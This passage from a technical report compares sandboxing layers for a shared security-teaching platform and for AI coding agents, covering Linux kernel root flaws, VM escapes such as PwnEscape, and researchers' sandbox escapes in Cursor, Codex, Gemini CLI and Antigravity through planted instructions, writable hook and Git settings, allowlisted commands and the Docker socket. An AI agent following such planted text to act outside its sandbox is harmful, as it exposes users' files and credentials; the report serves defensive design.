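The public vulnerability record for Copy Fail described the fix on 22 April, a week before the researchers revealed how to exploit the flaw. On the day of the disclosure, Ubuntu issued a temporary measure that disabled the affected module. New kernels followed, but one of the updates containing the fix, Ubuntu's *USN-8277-1* (2026), is dated 19 May, 20 days after the disclosure. A server that needed that update would have depended on the temporary measure until then.

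AlmaLinux's *ALSA-2026:16206* (2026) records a kernel update for Dirty Frag on 12 May, five days after that flaw was disclosed. When Fragnesia became public the next day, AlmaLinux immediately released patched kernels for testing. It normally follows Red Hat, which had no patch yet, but AlmaLinux said it did not want to wait because the flaw was trivial to exploit.

Another flaw, which the AlmaLinux team called ssh-keysign-pwn, followed two days later. By AlmaLinux's count, it was the fourth kernel flaw disclosed in roughly two weeks that could give a local user root access. One production update then fixed this flaw and Fragnesia. An administrator who had restarted a server for Dirty Frag on 12 May would have needed to restart it again within days.

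Ubuntu can install security updates automatically within 24 hours of their release, but the old kernel keeps running until someone restarts the machine. On DOJO, a restart would close every learner's running programs, although files in home directories would remain. Updating the DOJO software also interrupts the service but doesn't replace the host's kernel.

A teaching platform may never have a convenient time to restart. Nelson and colleagues' *Open Cybersecurity Education* describes a platform that people around the world use throughout the year. The university's introductory course alone has about 600 to 1,000 students a term. For Copy Fail, SUSE, another Linux vendor, provided live patches, which repair the kernel while it is running. Where available, live patches would suit a teaching platform well.

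Temporary measures can protect a server until a restart, and some would cause very little disruption to a teaching platform. Staff could disable the IPsec and RxRPC modules unless an exercise needs them. They could also add a rule to DOJO's seccomp filter to block the type of connection that Copy Fail requires, as the CERT Coordination Center recommends for containers.

Turning off user namespaces would be more disruptive, since some exercises depend on them, and it wouldn't stop every attack. Red Hat recommends it against the IPsec flaws for customers who can't disable IPsec, but the University of Cologne notes that the RxRPC half of Dirty Frag works without creating namespaces. Ubuntu also warns that disabling only one of the two networking components leaves the other open to attack.

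If an attacker exploited the server before staff applied a temporary measure, altered pages could still be in memory. AlmaLinux advises clearing the page cache in that case so that the kernel reads clean files from the disk again. Clearing the cache can't undo anything the attacker did after becoming root.

Old flaws remain useful to attackers. On 28 October 2026, more than five months after Fragnesia became public, the US Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency (CISA) added it to its list of flaws that attackers are known to exploit and set a three-day deadline for action. Platform operators who have postponed a restart because nobody seems to be using an exploit can't assume that this will last.

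### When the disclosure comes before the fix

Fast patching does not help when no patch exists. On 20 and 21 October 2026, Trend Micro's Zero Day Initiative, which collects reports of software flaws, sent six reports to developers and to public mailing lists. Slashdot's *Several Linux Kernel Vulnerabilities Accidentally Posted To Public Kernel Mailing List* (2026) says this seems to have been a mistake, and that the kernel reports should have gone to a private security list.

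*Linux Flaws Exposed Before Fixes as Root Exploit Goes Public* (Mascellino, 2026) describes ZDI-CAN-33367, a flaw in a part of the networking code that the Dirty Frag fix did not cover. The flaw again let ordinary users change the cached contents of files they could only read. A working exploit was public before the kernel's developers had merged a fix. The support company TuxCare used it to get a root shell on recent versions of AlmaLinux, CloudLinux, Debian and Ubuntu.

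The other five reports were less relevant to a typical teaching server. Two concerned the kernel's service for sharing files with Windows computers, and another affected a graphics driver for VMware virtual machines. The security company Sysdig advised administrators to set priorities by the components they use, rather than by severity scores alone. The two file-sharing flaws had the highest scores, but a server without that service could ignore them. ZDI-CAN-33367 scored lower but was much more dangerous to a platform that gives people accounts.

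Sysdig had heard of no real attacks by 24 October. AlmaLinux was testing patched kernels by then but had not released them for general use. Sysdig expected restricting user namespaces to block the public exploit, though TuxCare had not confirmed this.

Under that advice, DOJO would have to disable a feature some of its exercises require or leave it on while a root exploit was publicly available. Staff could instead suspend the exercises that need namespaces and tighten the filter for everyone else. If they didn't trust the untested measure, they could close the platform to the public until a patch arrived, but this would considerably disrupt people in the middle of a course.

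The Hacker News' *Linux Kernel TCP Flaw With 9.8 CVSS Score Affects Ubuntu, Red Hat* (2026) reports another vulnerability disclosed that month, a flaw in the kernel's handling of internet connections that Ubuntu and Red Hat had not yet fixed. Anthropic said it had exploited the flaw to run commands as root on servers that use Multipath TCP, an extension that can spread one connection over several network routes. That attack would not work on servers that don't use the extension.

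An outsider usually has to find a way to run code on a machine before they can use a local exploit. pwn.college lets everyone who signs up run code in a workspace with compilers and debuggers, and its kernel exercises are good preparation for adapting a new exploit to a different server. Most learners don't want to attack the platform, but staff can't rely on that being true of everyone.

Training environments are more likely to be attacked with a public exploit than a secret one. gHale (2026), in *Linux Kernel Bug Could Elevate Privileges*, reports that Google paid researchers $92,337 for demonstrating root access through a kernel flaw called Bad Epoll. Someone who finds such a flaw has more to gain from a reward like that than from using the flaw to pass a course. Once the exploit is public, a student can try it with almost no effort, and may do so out of curiosity alone.

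Many more of these disclosures will probably follow, partly because AI helps researchers search the kernel. An AI tool helped find Copy Fail, and *AI-Assisted Bug Hunt Uncovers Linux Kernel 0-Day in net/sched* (Mascellino, 2026) reports another flaw in July that could give a user root access. In late November, *Linux users beware* (Fadilpašić, 2026) covered a memory error that had been in Linux for 12 years. These discoveries should make the kernel safer in the long run, but until then each one is another patch that operators of shared servers have to install in time.

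### How other platforms divide the risk

KYPO gives students separate virtual machines, so a student who exploits a kernel flaw in one gains control of that machine only. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili criticise KYPO for the computing resources this takes and for leaving out tools that would help students find their mistakes.

*Labtainers* (Irvine, Thompson and colleagues, 2017) moves the risk to students' own computers. Its exercises run in containers on a student's Linux system, which can be a virtual machine on a laptop. The containers all share that system's kernel, so changing a kernel setting in one exercise affects the others. Classmates do not share this kernel, so a kernel exploit puts only that student's machine at risk. Irvine and colleagues chose containers because a laptop that can barely run two virtual machines can easily run several containers.

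The disadvantage is that students control the computer that stores the evidence of their work. Labtainers records the input and output of selected programs through additions to the shell, and saves the records in the student's home directory. Irvine and colleagues acknowledge that curious students will notice this. A flag would be hard to keep secret on such a machine, whereas DOJO can keep one secret because the university controls the server.

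Google's kCTF, which runs exercises on a cluster of servers, and the competition platform picoCTF avoid some of the danger by not giving learners a full workspace alongside the exercise. On picoCTF, learners work in one environment and connect to the exercise over the network. This gives them fewer ways to attack the machine that hosts the exercise, but it also makes their solutions harder to debug, a problem Nelson and Shoshitaishvili built DOJO to solve.

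SENSAI's collector can watch all the learners from one place because their terminals share a kernel. If each learner had a separate virtual machine, a probe in the host's kernel would not capture the terminals inside it, so the platform would need a collector in every machine. A learner who became root in their own machine could switch off its collector or feed it false text, but could no longer use it to reach other learners' terminals.

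## What does each layer of isolation stop, and what does it cost?

Most sandboxes combine several mechanisms, each of which blocks some attacks and lets others through. The mechanisms, roughly from weakest to strongest, are separate user accounts, containers, access-control profiles, user-space kernels and virtual machines. *AI Code Sandboxes* (Andronchik and Lokhmakov, 2026) compares five AI-sandbox products on six measures, including how much of the host a program can reach, how much information leaks and how quickly patches appear. It concludes that no single measure is enough to compare the products.

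### Separate user accounts

If the 250 learners in the earlier example each had an account on an ordinary shared server, a project one of them built could not read a classmate's private files.

It could still read everything belonging to the learner who typed `make`, including their login keys. Accounts also don't protect against kernel flaws like the one described in AlmaLinux's *ZDI-CAN-33367* (2026), which let ordinary users alter root's files.

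Accounts use almost no memory or processor time, but they can be inconvenient. A developer who runs a coding agent under a second account has to give that account access to the project and then manage ownership of the files it creates. On pwn.college, every learner works as "hacker" in their own container, so accounts do not separate them.

### Containers

Several kernel features isolate a container. Namespaces give the container its own view of processes, files and the network, so a learner can't stop a classmate's program. Capabilities and seccomp filters, described earlier, restrict which kernel operations its programs can use, so even root in a container normally can't load a kernel module. Control groups limit how much memory and processor time a group of processes can use and how many processes it can start. These limits prevent a program that endlessly copies itself from freezing the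 server for the whole class.

A seccomp filter can check only the numbers a program passes with a system call. When a program opens a file, one of those numbers is the memory address of the file's name, and the filter can't read what is stored there. It can therefore block a program from opening files altogether, but it can't block access to a particular file by name.

A seccomp filter also can't stop an attack that uses only the system calls it permits. *Dirty Frag* describes a test in which an ordinary user in a Docker container became root in under two seconds with the filter on, because it allowed every call the exploit needed. The testers then read a password file, the host kernel's start-up options and the paths where Docker stores its files. This doesn't prove that they escaped the container, because root can read the container's own password file and the other two items are often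 visible from inside a container.

sysdesign-wiki's *Docker* summarises an article by engineers at the design-software company Figma, who warn that containers "are not automatically secure sandboxes". By their account, the isolation depends on the software that starts the container, the parts of the kernel it can reach, and the settings. A mistake in any of these could let a hostile program run code on the host.

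Containers take few computing resources to run, as DOJO's 250 learners on one server show, but adding them to an existing system can take a lot of engineering work. Figma considered Docker for isolating a program called RenderServer and decided against it because its engineers would have had to build a new service and change several others. They chose nsjail, a command-line tool that applies the same kernel features as Docker to one program at a time.

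### Access-control profiles

A coding agent runs under the same account as the developer who started it, so file permissions give both the same access. An access-control profile can restrict the agent separately. It is a set of rules for a particular program, which the kernel applies in addition to the usual permissions.

AppArmor, which Ubuntu uses, identifies files by their paths. SELinux, which Red Hat uses, labels every process and file and has rules for which labels may interact. An administrator normally writes the rules for both. Landlock lets an ordinary Linux program restrict itself without an administrator's help. Any program that the restricted program then starts inherits the restrictions and can't remove them. Seatbelt does a similar job on Macs.

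Suppose a planted instruction makes an agent run a command that reads the developer's login keys. If the sandbox profile denies access to the folder that holds the keys, the kernel blocks the read, even though the developer's account owns the keys. This works whether or not the model recognised the attack.

A profile does not prevent harm that its rules allow. An agent with permission to edit a project can delete the project or add harmful code to it. A kernel flaw can also defeat a profile, since the kernel enforces it.

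The checks take little time to run. Most of the work is writing the rules and keeping them up to date, which would be especially hard on a security course, where learners use unusual tools in unexpected ways.

### Allowing or denying by default

An allow-by-default policy permits everything except what someone has listed. A developer might let an agent read the whole disk except the folder that holds login keys. If the developer later installs a cloud tool that stores its password in a different folder, the agent can read the password, and nothing warns the developer.

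A deny-by-default policy permits only what somebody has listed, such as the project folder and the system's libraries, so a new password is safe even if nobody thought to protect it. But legitimate work fails whenever it needs something that isn't on the list. These failures at least produce an error message, while a gap in an allow-by-default policy can go unnoticed until somebody exploits it.

Docker's standard seccomp filter blocks any system call that isn't on its allowlist. If a kernel update adds a new system call, programs in containers can't use it until Docker's developers add it to the allowlist. DOJO's staff kept this approach when they loosened the filter, adding only the calls their exercises needed.

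Some products block one kind of access but allow another. By default, the sandbox Anthropic added to Claude Code in October 2025 let commands read most of the computer but write only to the project folder. This is convenient because compilers and other tools read files from many places but write to few. But commands can also read login keys unless the user blocks access to them, so the network rules have to block commands from sending the keys elsewhere.

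### Why restrict both files and the network?

iximiuz Labs, a training site for system administrators, teaches that sandboxing has three parts, which isolate processes, files and the network. If one part is missing, an attacker can often get around the others.

Suppose a sandbox restricts which files an agent can read but leaves the network open. The agent still has to read the project, and if the project contains an access token, a planted instruction can make the agent send the token to any server.

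If the sandbox blocks the network but lets the agent write anywhere in the home directory, a planted instruction can make the agent add a command to the shell's settings file. The next time the user opens a terminal, that command runs outside the sandbox, with full network access. Anthropic's documentation for the Claude Code sandbox gave similar reasons for restricting both network access and file writes.

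Vercel, a cloud company that rents out sandboxes for running agents' code, warns that an agent doesn't have to break out of a virtual machine if the sandbox's designers have overlooked a single network path. According to Compare the Cloud's *Vercel Stakes $1 Million on Nobody Breaking Its AI Sandbox* (2026), Vercel runs customers' code in a container inside a small virtual machine, and a firewall on the host checks outgoing connections and address lookups. A program that became root inside the virtual machine could switch off a firewall there, but not one on the host.

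Network rules for an agent's commands don't limit what the model provider receives. The program that calls the model has to contact the provider to work, so it normally runs outside those rules. If a command prints an access token, the token can leave the machine in the next request to the model, even if the command had no network access.

### A second kernel in an ordinary program

gVisor puts another kernel between a container and the host. When a program in the container makes a system call, gVisor intercepts it and carries out most of the work itself, as an ordinary process with few rights. It sometimes needs the host's kernel, but it uses far fewer of that kernel's functions than a normal container can.

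gVisor would probably have stopped a learner from using Copy Fail against the server, because it would have handled the request itself instead of passing it to the faulty encryption module in the host's kernel. An attacker would usually have to exploit a flaw in gVisor, and then another in the small part of the host's kernel that gVisor uses, to reach the host.

gVisor can replace runC, the component that Docker normally uses to start containers, as sysdesign-wiki notes, so a platform could keep its existing container images. The gVisor project's website claims that gVisor starts faster and uses fewer resources than small virtual machines. It also points out that gVisor runs inside an ordinary rented virtual machine, while its competitors need a physical server. The website gives no figures for this comparison, and the project has an obvious interest in it.

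In 2019, researchers at the University of Wisconsin–Madison found that simple system calls took 2.2 times as long in gVisor as in ordinary containers, and opening a file took 216 times as long. gVisor's developers have since reworked how it handles files, so the size of the slowdown has probably changed. Still, a program that mostly calculates loses little speed, but a build that opens thousands of small files can lose a lot.

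gVisor also does not reproduce every feature of Linux. In a security course, exercises that depend on unusual kernel behaviour might fail, or might teach learners how gVisor behaves instead of how Linux does.

### Virtual machines and microVMs

A program in a virtual machine makes its system calls to that machine's own kernel, called the guest kernel. The processor keeps the guest's memory separate from the host's. On a Linux host, the kernel's KVM (Kernel-based Virtual Machine) component manages this separation, and a program such as QEMU imitates the disk, network card and other devices.

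QEMU can emulate many kinds of hardware, which gives an attacker a lot of code to search for flaws. Amazon's Firecracker runs small virtual machines, called microVMs, and emulates only a few simple devices.

E2B, which sells Firecracker sandboxes, explains that Copy Fail could not spread between its customers because each microVM has its own page cache. An attacker could alter only the cached files in their own machine. With containers, a write affects only those that share the cached file, so E2B overstates the danger when it says the write reaches every other customer on the host. On a teaching platform, though, most containers could share the file.

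MicroVMs add little overhead. Amazon's engineers reported in 2020 that Firecracker started a guest's programs within 125 milliseconds and used less than 5 megabytes of memory per machine beyond the guest's own. A learner opening an exercise would not notice the delay.

The host's kernel still does some work for each guest, and flaws in that work can let an attacker out. One such flaw, Januscape, was in KVM. According to Red Hat's *CVE-2026-53359*, an attacker with privileged access inside a guest could make the host use memory it had already released, which could crash the host and might let the attacker take it over.

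Linux Magazine's *New Linux Flaw Lets Attackers Escape VMs* adds that an attacker can use Januscape to become root on the host if every user can write to KVM's device file. This may affect DOJO, which runs QEMU with KVM inside the learner's container for its kernel exercises. If learners can open the device file, a flaw in KVM puts the server at risk even though each learner works in a container. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili do not state who can open the file.

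Zapscape, another KVM flaw, affected hosts that let untrusted guests run their own virtual machines. The Hacker News (2026) reported in August that an attacker who controlled the kernel of such a guest could run commands on the host as root.

DOJO would face this kind of risk if it gave every learner a virtual machine, because the kernel exercises would then need a second virtual machine inside the first. Staff could have QEMU emulate the processor in software, but this is much slower. They could also run the second machine next to the learner's, but the shared files that made these exercises bearable would then have to pass between two virtual machines.

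### PwnEscape

In October 2026 researchers disclosed a flaw that let code in a virtual machine attack the host through its network connection. AlmaLinux's *PwnEscape (CVE-2026-99999)* (2026) explains that the flaw was in the host kernel's code for handling internet packets, not in KVM, despite the nickname.

Most packets contain a checksum, a number that lets the receiver detect damaged data. A guest can save time by leaving the calculation to the host. It sends the packet with a note of where the checksum belongs.

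The host's kernel trusted this note, so a hostile guest could give a position inside the packet's header, which holds the addresses and lengths. The host would then write two bytes of the attacker's choosing over a header it had already checked, according to Intruder's *CVE-2026-99999* (2026).

In AlmaLinux's example, this changed the header's stated length from 5 to 15. The field counts in four-byte units, so when the host split the packet into fragments, it treated a 20-byte header as 60 bytes long.

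Paulos Yibelo of the security firm pwn.ai found the PwnEscape flaw in the Linux kernel during a contest in which Vercel offered money for breaking its sandbox. The Hacker News' *Critical PwnEscape Linux Kernel Vulnerability Lets Guest VMs Read Host Memory* (2026) describes three results.

- On Vercel's live service, each packet from a guest could bring back about 32 bytes of the host's memory. At that rate, a megabyte takes about 33,000 packets, which a program can send quickly. Vercel said that nobody in the contest had shown that they could read a customer's files or secrets.
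- On Yibelo's own machines, two packets were enough to crash a host and every sandbox on it.
- On the same machines, Yibelo ran commands on the host as root. Yibelo stressed that this was a laboratory result and did not claim to have done it on any company's live servers.

Some of the laboratory machines ran Firecracker. iTnews' *Researchers turn PwnEscape Linux flaw into Firecracker breakout* says the flaw undercuts defence in depth, the use of several layers of protection. Vercel's customers were isolated by both a container and a microVM, but neither layer corrected the error on the host.

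An attacker must already control a guest whose packets pass through the host's networking code, so sending packets over the internet is not enough to exploit the flaw. The Hacker News reported no known real-world attacks. But a sandbox service, or a platform that runs a virtual machine for each learner, would give every user the access the attack requires.

DOJO's current practice machines are probably not exposed in this way, because QEMU handles their network traffic itself and opens ordinary connections for them. A server that runs only containers still needs the update. AlmaLinux traces the flaw to two kernel additions, from 2008 and 2010, and one of them concerns packet sockets, which programs can use without a virtual machine.

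The fix makes the kernel check, before it writes anything, that the checksum's position is not inside the header. The developers added this check in five places. They call it a "defence in depth measure" because the kernel should not accept such packets in the first place. In a statement reproduced by Intruder, they say that a fuller check on incoming packets needs more work.

On 16 October, AlmaLinux had released patched kernels only for testing. Three days later, *Alerte maximale dans le cloud* (Guyot, 2026) reported that hosting companies had begun to restart their servers and that Debian was publishing fixes. Operators who use virtual machines therefore still face the urgent restarts that containers require. Restarting a host interrupts every guest unless the operator can move them to another server first.

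Virtual machines probably still fail less often than containers. Three virtual machine escapes, Januscape, Zapscape and PwnEscape, became public over a longer period than the four local root flaws of spring 2026. This is not a systematic count, and attackers may simply have put less effort into virtual machines. Still, there is good reason to expect the difference, because a program in a container can use far more of the host's kernel than a virtual machine can.

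### What would virtual machines cost a class of 250?

DOJO's server has 256 gigabytes of memory, or about 1 gigabyte for each of 250 learners. Nelson and Shoshitaishvili say the server can support this many because learners spend most of their time thinking, while their containers sit idle.

If each learner's virtual machine needs 2 gigabytes of reserved memory, the class would need 500 gigabytes, about twice what the server has. At most 128 learners could work at once, even if the host used no memory itself. The 2-gigabyte figure is an unmeasured assumption, and a learner who opens a large graphical analysis tool might need more.

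The processor is less of an obstacle. There are about six learners for each of the 40 cores, and virtual machines can share a core much as containers do.

Containers can share one cached copy of a compiler in memory, but virtual machines normally keep separate copies. If each of 250 learners used 300 megabytes of the same tools, the separate copies would take up 75 gigabytes.

To save memory, a host can assign each guest 2 gigabytes but supply the memory only when the guest uses it. This works while most learners are idle, but if the whole class starts a large build before a deadline, the host may run out of memory and have to stop some guests. A host can also take back memory that a guest isn't using, though guests tend to fill spare memory with cached files.

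The host can also save memory by finding identical pages in different guests and keeping a single copy. The search uses processor time, and sharing pages weakens the isolation. A guest that writes to a merged page has to wait while the host makes a new copy, and timing that delay can reveal that another guest holds the same data. Merging is therefore a poor choice for a platform that uses virtual machines to keep learners apart.

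A compromise would be to put several learners' containers in each virtual machine. The table compares this with the other two arrangements. It assumes 1 gigabyte per learner in the shared machines and leaves out memory for the guest kernels and the host.

| Arrangement | Memory for 250 learners | Classmates on the same kernel |
|---|---|---|
| One container each | About 250 GB | 249 |
| 25 virtual machines with 10 containers each | About 250 GB | 9 |
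| One virtual machine each | About 500 GB | 0 |

With ten learners to a virtual machine, a kernel exploit like Copy Fail would expose nine classmates instead of 249. The server would need somewhat more memory than it has, and staff would have to update 25 guest kernels as well as the host's. They could also give separate machines only to learners working on kernel exercises, who are the most likely to know how to attack a kernel. But anyone who signs up can run a public exploit, so the other learners would still need protection from each other.

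### Matching the layers to the routes of harm

The table compares the layers against the four routes of harm in the failed-build example, assuming that staff have configured each layer sensibly.

| Layer | Private data sent to the model | Planted instructions | Break through the kernel | Files trusted outside the sandbox |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Separate accounts | Keeps other accounts' private files out | Limits commands to one account's rights | No protection | Protects other accounts' files |
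| Container | Keeps out files that staff have not shared with it | Limits commands to the container | Blocks some requests that an exploit may need | Protects files outside shared folders |
| Access-control profile | Can block chosen files | Can block chosen files and, in some systems, connections | Little protection | Can make chosen files read-only |
| gVisor | Same as a container | Same as a container | Puts most of the host's kernel out of reach | Same as a container |
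| Virtual machine | Same as a container | Same as a container | Exposes the guest's kernel, and less of the host's | Same as a container |

Moving from a container to gVisor or a virtual machine improves protection against kernel flaws but not against the other three routes. A tutor running in a virtual machine would still send the same token to the model provider, and a planted sentence would be just as persuasive.

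### Where should the collector sit?

If DOJO moved its learners to gVisor or virtual machines, SENSAI's collector could no longer watch every terminal from the host's kernel. The platform would have to move the collector, and could give it fewer privileges in the process.

The part that captures text could run inside each learner's sandbox and see only that learner's terminals and files. Because the learner might take it over, it should hold nothing worth stealing, especially not the key the platform uses to pay for the model.

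The separate process recommended earlier for interpreting each learner's terminal codes would also remove secrets. It would run outside the sandbox, so the redaction step, like Vercel's firewall, would be out of reach of the code it has to control. The platform should identify whose text it is by the connection it arrives on, since a learner could forge a name in the text itself.

The software that holds the tutor's system prompt, the chat histories and the key for the model should run on a different machine from the learners' programs. Someone who escaped from a sandbox could then read text passing through the machine that runs those programs, but could not rewrite the system prompt or read the stored chat histories.

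If DOJO keeps its containers, the kernel probe can stay where it is, preferably with the narrower pair of capabilities instead of full administrator rights. Nothing running on the server would protect the probe from a learner who took over the kernel, but moving the chat histories and the model key off the server would limit what that learner could get.

A platform that also uses the records as evidence of cheating needs a collector that learners can't control. It could record terminal traffic on the server that connects learners' browsers to their sandboxes. Recording there requires no privileged kernel access, and learners can't switch it off. But it would miss programs whose output never reaches the browser, and it would capture graphical desktops as images instead of text.

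## How does damage get out of a sandbox that was not broken?

A coding agent can stay within every limit of its sandbox and still get a command to run outside it, because other programs on the computer trust the files the agent writes. For example, an editor reads settings from the project folder, and some of those settings make it run commands.

In July 2026 Pillar Security, a company that sells tools for monitoring coding agents, published seven reports of escapes from Cursor, OpenAI's Codex and two Google products, Gemini CLI and the code editor Antigravity. Cohen, Lisichkin and Fogel (2026) conclude in *The Week of Sandbox Escapes* that in almost every case the agent only had to write something that trusted software outside the sandbox would later run or treat as safe, without breaking the sandbox itself.

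Four of the seven cases fit this description exactly. In the other three, the agent went further by either running a Git command that Codex had exempted from its sandbox or asking a service outside the sandbox to act for it. None of the seven depended on a kernel flaw like Copy Fail.

| Product | What the agent could do | What acted outside the sandbox | Maker's response |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cursor | Write hook settings | Cursor's hook engine | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
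| Cursor | Store Git's settings under another name | Cursor's Git extension | Fixed in 3.0.0 |
| Cursor | Replace a project's Python interpreter | Cursor's Python extension | Fixed in 3.1.2 |
| Codex | Use a pre-approved Git command to write a file | Git | Fixed in 0.95.0 |
| Antigravity | Use Mac functions that the profile left open | The Mac's application launcher | Rated hard to exploit, no fix reported |
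| Antigravity | Write an editor task | The editor's task runner | Rated hard to exploit, no fix reported |
| Cursor, Codex, Gemini CLI | Send requests to Docker | Docker's background service | Cursor fixed it, the others did not treat it as a bug |

Pillar benefits if buyers worry about this problem, because its product records which files an agent wrote and which programs later used them. But public records support most of its account. The US National Vulnerability Database (NVD) has entries for three of the Cursor cases: *CVE-2026-48124* (2026) on the hook settings, *CVE-2026-73217* (2026) on the Python interpreter and *CVE-2026-73218* (2026) on Docker. The severity scores, from 7.7 to 8.5 out of 10, came from GitHub, where Cursor publishes its advisories. NVD's staff had not made their own assessment, so the entries show that Cursor accepted the reports but don't independently confirm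 them.

*WS-2026-0013* (2026), a database entry from the security company Mend.io, describes the Codex flaw and its repair. This report relies on Pillar's account of the fix for the renamed Git settings, because Pillar was still waiting for a public identifier in July.

Most of the fixes were also several months old by then. Cursor 3.0 came out on 2 April, according to The Hacker News' *Critical Cursor Flaws Could Let Prompt Injection Escape Sandbox and Run Commands* (2026).

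In most of the demonstrations, the researchers gave the agent its harmful instructions directly instead of hiding them in a project. The reports therefore show what can happen once a model complies, but they do not measure how often one would.

### A profile that allowed too much

Antigravity's sandbox on Macs used a Seatbelt profile that allowed everything except what its developers had listed. Lisichkin (2026), in *Escaping Antigravity's Allow-Default Seatbelt*, found a dangerous operation missing from the list.

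macOS has a service that opens applications on request, and the applications it opens run outside the requesting program's sandbox. To keep this from becoming a way out, macOS labels the files that sandboxed programs create and refuses to launch them. Antigravity's profile let the agent contact the service. It also failed to block an operation that allowed the agent to create files without the label, so the agent could have its own application launched outside the sandbox. Apple had repaired a related weakness in 2023, but the repair had no effect under a profile this permissive.

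The remedy is a profile that denies by default. Lisichkin warns that developers who write one will spend a week tracking down unexplained hangs. Codex, Cursor and Gemini CLI all had such profiles, which blocked this route.

### Settings that are really code

A hook is a command that a program runs automatically at a set moment, such as the end of an agent's turn. Claude Code can read hooks from a settings file in the project folder, and Cursor accepted the same file for compatibility. Cohen (2026) found in *The hook was already in the workspace* that Cursor's sandbox let the agent write this file. When the agent finished its turn, Cursor ran the hook outside the sandbox, with the user's permissions and without asking for approval.

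Cohen suggests two fixes. Cursor could ask the user before running a hook, and show the command and the file it came from. Better still, it could run hooks in the same sandbox as the agent's other commands, so that a hook could do only what the agent could do. The NVD entry lists the flaw as fixed in version 3.0.0 but does not describe the fix.

Protecting dangerous files by name is unreliable, as two other Cursor cases show. Git's settings can specify a helper program for Git to run, so Cursor's sandbox blocked the agent from writing to the usual settings file. But Git can also keep its data in a folder with a different name, and *Git directories do not have to be called .git* (Cohen, 2026) found that the sandbox did not protect such a folder. Cursor's Git extension would notice the new repository, check its status and run the helper outside the sandbox. Cursor had fixed an earlier escape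 through Git settings in version 2.5, according to MITRE's *CVE-2026-26268* (2026).

The Python case was similar. A Python project often contains its own interpreter, the program that runs Python code. Cursor's Python extension works outside the sandbox and runs each interpreter it finds to check its version. *The sandbox let me edit a venv, and something else ran it* (Lisichkin, 2026) showed that an agent could replace the interpreter with its own program, which the extension would then run. Blocking the usual names for interpreter folders would not help, because the extension recognises these folders by their contents. Lisichkin recommends turning off the automatic search or preventing the agent from writing the files that the extension looks for.

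Antigravity had a list of protected settings files, but it left out the file that defines editor tasks. Lisichkin (2026), in *A time bomb in .vscode*, points out that a harmful task in that file could be set to run outside the sandbox the next time the user opened the project. Adding the file to the list would still leave any other forgotten file exposed. Lisichkin thinks even a list of permitted files would not solve the problem as long as the editor automatically runs settings that an agent wrote.

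### Were Google's two cases hard to exploit?

Google classified both Antigravity reports as valid vulnerabilities but lowered their severity because it considered them difficult to exploit. For the profile flaw, it said an attacker would need social engineering or a user who trusted a project containing hidden instructions. Google did not patch either flaw, according to The Next Web's *Researchers escaped four top AI coding agents’ sandboxes without ever breaking them*.

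Google's argument is stronger for the profile than for the editor task. The profile escape worked only if the user had turned off Secure Mode, which is on by default, and had set the agent to run commands without asking. Lisichkin replies that people choose that setting when they get tired of approving commands, and that they turn on the sandbox so they can stop worrying.

The editor task worked with Secure Mode on. The user only had to reopen the project, which developers do often. The attack still needed the model to follow planted text, but so did the Cursor cases, which Cursor rates as high severity in its advisories. Any one attempt may well fail, but an attacker can put the same text in many projects with little effort.

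### Why approving a command by name fails

Many agents have a list of commands they run without asking for approval. Codex's list included `git show`, which normally just displays a saved change. *GitPwned* (Fogel, 2026) found that the command's options also let an agent write any text to a file. An agent following planted instructions could use this to alter the project's Git settings so that another common Git command would start the attacker's program the next time someone ran it.

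Commands on the list skipped both the sandbox and the approval, so nothing else could catch the mistake. Bugcrowd, which screened reports for OpenAI, could not reproduce the attack at first because the model refused the planted instruction. Fogel answered that a model that refuses nine times may comply on the tenth, so the sandbox has to work when the model complies.

OpenAI agreed on a severity of 8.6 out of 10 and released a fix on 4 February 2026, four weeks after the report. According to Mend.io's entry, Codex now checks a Git command's arguments and any settings it overrides, and asks for approval unless the command is read-only.

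Trail of Bits' *Prompt injection to RCE in AI agents*, published in October 2025, explains why this kind of list keeps failing. The company got three popular agents to run code without approval, each with a single prompt. Many ordinary commands have options that write files or start other programs, so a search tool or a test runner can launch almost anything. Blocking every option would make the commands useless, and blocking only the dangerous ones requires someone to know all of the hundreds of options that the listed commands have.

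One of the three agents filtered options known to be dangerous, but Trail of Bits got around this with two commands whose options the filter did not check. One was `git show`, which Fogel reported to OpenAI three months later.

A better design gives the agent a fixed set of functions, such as a file search, and has ordinary code build the command from the agent's input. This design can fail if the agent supplies search text that looks like an option, because the command may treat it as one. Many programs accept a marker that ends the list of options, and developers can avoid the problem by putting it before the agent's text. Trail of Bits still recommends a sandbox as the main defence, since it restricts what a command can do regardless of its name and options.

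Backslash Security reports that Codex version 0.128.0, released on 30 April 2026, fixed the list again so that it no longer automatically approved another form of Git command. Even a list that checked every option could miss an unsafe command, because a command's behaviour also depends on the environment it runs in. Docker describes a Cursor flaw, disclosed in January 2026, in which changed environment variables altered what an approved command did.

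### Services that act for the agent

Docker starts containers through a background service that has root privileges. Other programs control the service through a socket, a connection point that looks like a file. As AkitaOnRails' *AI-Jail* (2026) points out, Docker's documentation warns that only trusted users should control the service, because it can share any folder on the computer with a container.

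Lisichkin (2026), in *One Docker socket to rule them all*, found that agents could use Docker's service to get around the stricter profiles of Cursor, Codex and Gemini CLI. The profiles restricted only the agent's own processes, and Docker's service ran outside them. On a Mac with Docker Desktop installed, an agent with network access could have Docker start a powerful container and use it to read and change the user's entire home directory.

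Lisichkin sent almost the same report to all three makers. Cursor rated the flaw as high severity and fixed it. OpenAI agreed that the behaviour was unintended and paid for the report. However, it classified the problem as informational and declined to request a CVE number, the public identifier for a vulnerability. It argued that Codex denies access to such sockets unless the user's profile explicitly allows it. The Gemini CLI team replied that its documentation already described the risk.

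Some summaries overstate how much the vendors fixed. Pillar's overview marks the Docker issue as fixed, although only Cursor had fixed it. The Next Web writes that three vendors patched their flaws and Google did not patch its two in Antigravity. But the four products come from only three companies, including Google, so at most two can have patched everything.

OpenAI's position is reasonable if users understand what they are allowing. In Lisichkin's test, turning on network access was enough to give the agent control of Docker, because macOS treats a connection to Docker's socket as a network operation. Someone who turned on network access to download packages would probably not expect that. OpenAI's reply described Codex's current permission system, so the stricter default may be newer than the version Lisichkin tested.

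A sandbox can block the socket by default, with an explanation of the risk for anyone who wants to open it. The developer of AI-Jail, a tool for confining agents, adopted this approach in July 2026.

### Did Claude Cowork's virtual machine fail?

A virtual machine can leave a similar opening if it shares too many files with the host. Claude Cowork is an Anthropic agent that works with files on a user's computer. On Macs, it ran in a Linux virtual machine, and users chose which folders to connect. Researchers at Accomplish AI connected one folder and sent a short message, and the agent read and changed files all over the Mac.

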